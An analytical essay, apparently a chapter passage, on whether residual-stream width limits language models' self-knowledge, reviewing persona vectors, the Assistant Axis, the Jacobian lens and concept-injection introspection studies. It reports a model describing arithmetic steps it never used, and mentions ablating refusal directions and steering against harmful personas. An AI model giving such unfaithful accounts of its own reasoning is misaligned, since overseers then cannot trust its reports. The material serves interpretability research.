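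A critic of the second position could argue that the unexplained variance contains a rich, dense self-model. It might, but the amount of unexplained variance is poor evidence for that. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the direction with the most variance at one site had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token, although an autoencoder had used 593 entries for it. An unexplained fifth of the variance could contain thousands of important quantities or hardly any. The hundred or so dense entries in Gemma 2 2B are best taken as a rough count of what this method can detect.

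### Character as a few directions

Research on the character that a model adopts avoids this problem, because it works with averages of activations and needs no sparse dictionary. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. They prompted a model to show a trait and to suppress it, and averaged the activations over each set of responses. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

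v = mean(h when showing the trait) − mean(h when suppressing it)

Adding a multiple of v to the stream strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure can start from only a plain-language description of the trait.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, count seven such vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. They note that the vectors are not independent, since they shift together during fine-tuning. *PERSONA* (2026) used the same procedure to extract ten more, one for each end of the five personality dimensions that psychologists commonly use. These counts don't show how many such vectors a model has, because researchers chose the traits in advance.

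Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, surveyed character more broadly by having three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. In each role, a model answered 240 questions with five different prompts, for a total of 1,200 responses. After discarding responses that were out of character, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations for each role and looked for the directions in which these averages differed most. They needed 4 directions in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B to account for 70% of the variation between roles. Nineteen directions are 0.23% of Llama's width of 8,192. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) likewise reports two dominant axes among a model's trait directions, which match the warmth and competence by which people judge one another.

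In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles like evaluator and consultant. The models' default persona lay close to the evaluator and consultant end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average activation in the default persona minus the average over all fully played roles.

A model's position on this axis affects its behaviour. Lu and colleagues fixed a minimum τ for the position and changed the stream at several layers by the rule

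h ← h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0),

where v is the axis scaled to length 1. If the position v·h is already above τ, nothing changes. If it is lower, the rule raises it to τ. With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses to prompts that impose a harmful persona by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

The position also changes during a conversation. It stayed near the assistant end when simulated users asked for help with code, and drifted away when they revealed emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. The latest user message predicted the model's position fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from its previous position. The model's persona therefore seems to depend largely on the latest message and little on its previous position. Asking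 a model about itself can also change the state the question is about.

These results show that a small number of directions can summarise a broad disposition, and that later layers use them. It is less clear whether they represent the model itself. When Lu and colleagues fed the same responses to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, they found nearly identical directions. Pushing base models along the axis made them write as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. The directions may therefore describe whoever is speaking in a text. After further training, that speaker is usually the assistant, so a description of the speaker also describes how the model is about to behave.

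Beckmann and Butlin cite a finding that comes closer to a representation of the model's own state. Gilg and colleagues identified a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. It is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but under an evil persona it becomes strongly active for phishing. The direction therefore reflects the current persona's preferences and doesn't just identify the task.

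The method of Lu and colleagues probably understates how many dimensions character takes up. Averaging over whole responses removes anything that changes from token to token, and counting only enough dimensions to explain 70% of the variation leaves out any that explain the other 30%. An average also can't distinguish a direction that is active on every token from one that is strongly active on a few. The components of persona space are prominent, though, together accounting for between 19% and 34% of all variation in activations on ordinary assistant responses.

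### Two hundred quantities or three thousand

Suppose a self-model tracks 200 quantities that change at every token, such as confidence, position in the text, several aspects of persona and a few registers for current intentions. If each has its own dimension, they take up 2.4% of a stream of width 8,192. In the earlier example with ten million features, the remaining dimensions could carry about 62 active features, compared with 63 for the whole stream. If interference loss is proportional to 1/d, as in the toy model of Liu and colleagues, losing those 200 dimensions raises it by 2.5%.

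The network has to keep other features out of these dimensions, but reserving them is much better here than giving the 200 quantities random directions at full strength. The quantities would then add interference to every readout. With 60 task features active, the typical cross-talk would rise from 0.086 to √(260/8,192) ≈ 0.18, and about 50,000 of the ten million readings would be off by more than 1/2.

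By contrast, a record of individual neurons would be dense. If 10% of the 32,768 neurons in an MLP layer are active on a given token, a record of that one layer contains about 3,300 values at once. With random directions, the typical cross-talk would be 0.63, and 43% of linear readings would be off by more than 1/2. Basis pursuit would need a width of about 19,200 by the earlier formula. At width 8,192, that formula guarantees recovery of only about 990 active neurons out of 32,768, though the true limit may be somewhat higher. Reserving dimensions would not solve this either. A different set of neurons is active on each token, so every neuron would need its own dimension, which would take four times the width.

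Identifying the active neurons takes about 15,400 bits, 12% of what the stream can nominally hold, so the obstacle is again reading all of them at once. If only 1% of the neurons were active, the record would have about 330 values, which basis pursuit could recover but linear readouts could not.

A later layer that recomputed the neurons instead would need a copy of their input weights, and the stream would have changed by then. A less demanding option is to compute 200 weighted sums of the neurons, such as the total activity of a group that retrieves facts about people. These sums don't show which neuron did what, but they fit into the same 2.4% of the width. Density therefore seriously constrains a self-model that tracks a layer neuron by neuron, but barely constrains one that tracks a few hundred summary variables. Between these cases, the width needed and the interference loss rise steadily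 with the number of summaries. Two thousand independent summaries would take up 24% of the width and, by the same 1/d rule, raise the interference loss by about a third.

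## How much of their own state language models report

A few hundred summary variables would fit easily into the residual stream, but trained models report much less about themselves than that. The stream may be too narrow to carry more, in which case reports should improve only when it becomes wider or less crowded. The information may also be in the stream, but in a form that the layers producing reports don't read. If so, it should become reportable when researchers move it to different directions. Or training may have taught the model not to report it, in which case a small change to the weights or the prompt should help while the width stays the same.

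### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on format. It introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose we slightly change the stream vector h at one layer and position t. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at position t and at all later positions t′. For small changes the effect is proportional to the cause, and a d × d matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the proportions. In any single text, this matrix mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular use the text makes of it. The researchers therefore averaged it over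 positions and a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), over all t, all t′ from t onwards, and all texts

Multiplying h by J, normalising the result and applying the model's output matrix U gives a score for every token. Each row of UJ is one token's direction. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, which works well only in late layers.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the stream's component along the spider direction with one along the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

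A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the token directions together can span the whole stream. The researchers therefore limit the J-space to vectors that combine a small number of token directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

### Twenty-five words at a time

The researchers estimated how much the J-space holds at once by approximating the stream vector with more and more token directions, until adding another helped less than adding a random direction would. They reached this point almost immediately in the first third of the layers, and typically at about 25 directions in the middle layers. These directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

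Several directions can together express one idea, so this is not a count of ideas. In another test, the model read lists of 80 words. The researchers counted a word as present if it ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point, and one or two at any single layer. The number did not grow as the list went on. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few words, including words the model had not read yet.

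The model had not read these words, so it can't have been storing 80 separate items. It was representing the category, which probably raised the scores of all the related words together, as a single shared value activated all three features in the earlier example. After eight animals, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

Choosing 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 330 bits, or 0.5% of what a stream of width 4,096 can nominally hold, so raw capacity doesn't explain the figure of 25. Interference might, since a linear readout in the earlier example with 8,192 dimensions could handle about 60 active features. But the comparison is only suggestive, because that example used random directions and the J-space shares the stream with features that account for most of the stream's activity.

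The one or two unrelated words per layer are harder to attribute to interference. The model had little need to keep old words active, because attention can retrieve them when needed. The list test therefore measures what the model keeps in the J-space, which may be much less than it could keep there. But load seems to matter in some tasks. The model could represent two concepts at once when instructed to, but had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic silently while also representing an unrelated concept.

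### The same concept in two formats

A concept can be in the stream without being in the J-space. The Anthropic researchers recorded the model's activations when someone asked about a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, built from 16 token directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

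Next, they told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and to name it. Before it answered, they replaced the chosen item's vector with another item's, for example soccer's with rugby's. Replacing only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced only the remainder. This small effect of the remainder disappeared when they held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed, so the remainder seems to affect reports only by first changing the J-space.

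The researchers scaled all these changes to the same size, which enlarged the J-space part nearly fourfold relative to the rest. The test therefore measures how effective each kind of direction is at equal size, but not how much each contributes when the model runs normally.

The result may also be partly true by construction, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. This is less of a concern for a test of reasoning that used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the spider in the earlier example, because the exchanged concept was not the answer. Exchanging the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the J-space coordinates stayed fixed.

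Some information also enters the J-space only when a task requires the model to report it. When the model continued a passage with lines of roughly equal length, it used that length to break its own lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and the lens showed numbers at twenty positions. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but had no effect on the line breaks.

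This is strong evidence of a limit imposed by format. It also suggests that a model may be able to report many more facts over a conversation than it has in reportable form at any one moment.

Some computations may never take a form that the model can report. Ji-An and Xiong recount an earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several mechanisms to add 36 and 59, including one that recognises sums near 92. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described steps it had not used.

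### A learned bottleneck

The J-space is a bottleneck but not a limit of width, since the token directions spread over most of the stream's dimensions in the middle layers. They are distinguished by how the rest of the network processes them. MLP layers amplify them up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small group of attention heads specialises in copying J-space content to later positions. Switching off this group, which makes up 1% of the attention heads in the middle layers, reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, but changed its most likely next token at only 5% of positions.

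Different training might produce a larger workspace at the same width. Width may still have influenced the workspace's size, because interference makes it harder to keep many features readable at once. Comparing the J-spaces of similar models with different widths would help settle this, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves open how the J-space changes with model size.

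The lens may also miss part of what a model can report. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. The researchers could not interpret some readouts. They also don't know whether the early layers contain nothing the model can report or whether the averaged matrix fails that far from the output.

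The lens lists concepts without showing how they are related, which is its most serious limitation for studying self-models. It can show that "Paris" is active, but not whether Paris is the topic of the text or the model's own intended answer.

Some J-space content seems to concern the model itself. After post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, words such as "AI" and "assistant" appear in the J-space at the start of the model's turn. "Damn" appears when the model fails to suppress a thought it was told not to have. Suppressing the J-space made the model's descriptions of its stream of consciousness more mechanical, but it had a similar effect on the model's descriptions of other people's experiences. The J-space seems to supply material for describing any mind, including the model's own.

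### Noticing an injected concept

The Jacobian lens shows what a model is ready to output. Concept injection tests whether a model's reports about itself reflect a known change in its state. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025).

Lindsey computed a vector for each of 50 words, such as "bread". He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added one of the vectors to the stream at one layer while the model read and answered the question. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the word, because a model pushed into talking about bread could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own text.

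Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

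Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether models use their earlier states without being told to introspect. He inserted an unrelated word as the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as intended if he had injected the word's vector into the activations before that answer. Injecting the vector afterwards had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to use information about its earlier state and not just the text. This experiment worked best at a different layer, slightly over halfway through the network, so models probably have several separate ways of reading their states.

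Macar and colleagues traced a circuit in Gemma 3 27B that detects injections. Its evidence comes from hundreds of thousands of features, and no small group of them is essential. These features act on a much smaller set of "gate" features that make the model answer "no" by default. Resetting the leading gates to their usual activity during an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The circuit reduces this evidence to roughly one bit, which takes very little room in the residual stream.

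Post-training seems to create this ability. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B has public checkpoints from each stage of training, all with the same width. It first became able to distinguish the two cases after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

### Detection without identification

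In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used 821 concepts to test whether two of the largest open models could detect an injected concept and identify it. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected 3.6% to 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9% of trials. Llama 3.1 405B detected 4.3% to 31.7% of injections and named the right concept in 0.7% to 12.9% of trials.

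The wrong answers had little to do with the injected concepts. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 75% were "apple". Qwen also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when simply told to name a word.

When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at middle and late layers. Correct names also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. They conclude that the models detect an anomaly but can't reliably identify its content, and that correct names come mostly from the injection pushing the model towards the concept as it writes.

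In the nine-concept test by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, some information about the injected concept remained after the injection ended. With a plain question, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's internal activations carried 0.61 of a possible 3.17 bits about which concept had been injected. Adding the document on how introspection might work raised this to 1.05 bits, and one bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely candidates. Under the most favourable prompt, the model identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread", a difference that width alone wouldn't explain.

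Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection's effects may persist without the model recognising them as part of its own state. Macar and colleagues found that detecting an injected concept and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms. In either case, the concept is present in the activations, but the model has difficulty reporting it. This again looks more like a limit of format than of width.

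### What a "yes" means

An injection might make a model answer "yes" without detecting anything. According to Macar and colleagues, Victor Godet found that injections also made Mistral-22B more likely to answer "yes" when he asked whether 1 + 1 = 3. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions in Claude. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no shift on clear factual questions, but a shift of up to 26 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Godet later found that a model could detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers, so this bias probably isn't the whole explanation.

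Lederman and Mahowald used controls that were closer to the original question. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" just as often when they asked whether someone had injected a thought into another model as when they asked about Qwen itself, so these layers provide no good evidence of introspection. At other layers, it answered "yes" more often about itself. Even at those layers, under one setting, Qwen reported feeling as if it had hands in 29% of trials, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

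Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model may detect something odd without detecting that the oddity is in its own activations. They altered the text in some trials and the activations in others, and the three open models they tested could not reliably tell these apart. Similarly, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model did about as well when they wrongly described the injection as a change to its weights as when they described it correctly.

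In Lindsey's experiments, by contrast, Claude models could copy a sentence correctly and also name a concept injected while they read it, so they distinguished the concept from the text at least well enough for that task. Singh and colleagues would still want evidence of a separate process that takes the model's own computations as input, which they argue behaviour alone can't provide.

If the sceptics are right, these experiments show even less self-knowledge than the success rates suggest. That wouldn't show that the network's width limits self-knowledge, because a small report fits easily into the residual stream.

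### Gains at unchanged width

Several interventions make models much better at detecting injections without adding any dimensions:

| Change | Model | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document about introspection in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% to 39.9% | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| Removing directions associated with refusal | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% to 63.8% | 0% to 7.3% |
| Adding one trained vector | Gemma 3 27B | Up by 75 points | Stay at 0% |

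The first row gives the average probability of "yes", and the other two give the share of answers that claim detection.

The trained vector is the most informative case. Macar and colleagues trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. It improved detection, and the share of trials in which the model both detected and correctly named the injected concept rose by 55 percentage points. The vector is the same in every trial, so it contains no information about whether a concept was injected or which one. The activations must already have contained that information.

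These changes could not have raised detection rates so far if width had been what kept them low, so the models were originally reporting less than their width allowed. Fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. According to Macar and colleagues, Rivera and Africa used LoRA to train models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training data, with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may install a new mechanism and so reveal little about the original model's introspection. The conclusion about width would still hold in that case, because the new mechanism would have to work within the same stream.

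Removing refusal directions may have made Gemma more willing to say "yes" without making it better at detecting injections. Suppose the model says "yes" whenever its evidence for an injection exceeds a threshold, and that the evidence follows normal distributions of equal spread with and without an injection. The detection rate of 63.8% and false-alarm rate of 7.3% then imply that the two averages are 1.8 standard deviations apart. With the same evidence and a stricter threshold, a detection rate of 10.8% would come with about 0.1% false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

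A lower threshold is a less convincing explanation of the trained vector's effect. With averages 1.8 standard deviations apart, a threshold that detected 75% of injections would also produce false alarms in about 13% of trials without an injection, but Macar and colleagues observed none. However, they used stronger injections in that test, so the evidence may have been clearer from the start.

All these gains are in very small reports, since a correct answer conveys fewer than ten bits even with 821 candidates. A model could detect and name every injection and still lack the capacity for a continuously updated report of thousands of independent quantities. The gains are good evidence that width does not limit current reports of injected concepts, but they don't show how much richer a report could become before width did limit it.

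### The space a model can monitor

Ji-An and Xiong tried to measure how many different directions a model can monitor in its activations. They taught models to report their activations using labelled sentences about moral or immoral behaviour. Each label recorded whether the activations were above or below the median along the chosen direction.

Llama 3.1 8B did best on a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. It also did better on directions along which its activations varied more. But it did much worse than a simple classifier with full access to the activations, so the activations contained information that the model didn't use in its answers.

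Ji-An and Xiong estimate the number of dimensions a model can control, but not the number it can report. They had the model write sentences matching a given label. The change along the chosen direction was larger than the average change along other directions when the chosen direction was among the leading 32 directions of variation, but not when it was among the 128th to the 512th. This puts the controllable space at between 32 and 128 dimensions, out of 4,096.

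Llama 3.1 70B gave the same range, although its stream is twice as wide. This is only weak evidence that width doesn't set the size of this space. Ji-An and Xiong tested no directions between the 32nd and the 128th, so they would have missed an increase from 45 to 90. They also derived the directions from only 600 sentences on a single theme, and activations for 600 sentences can vary in at most 599 independent directions, however wide the stream is.

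The task may not measure self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues found that classifiers with access only to the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did. When they changed the labels so that sentence meaning no longer helped predict them, the models' performance moved closer to chance. The "monitorable" directions may therefore be properties of text that a model can learn to recognise from examples. Ji-An and Xiong don't claim that their task reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

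Limited width cannot explain some failures of self-monitoring. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, cannot tell how long its own written reasoning is, even though recording a length of up to 16,000 tokens takes only 14 bits.
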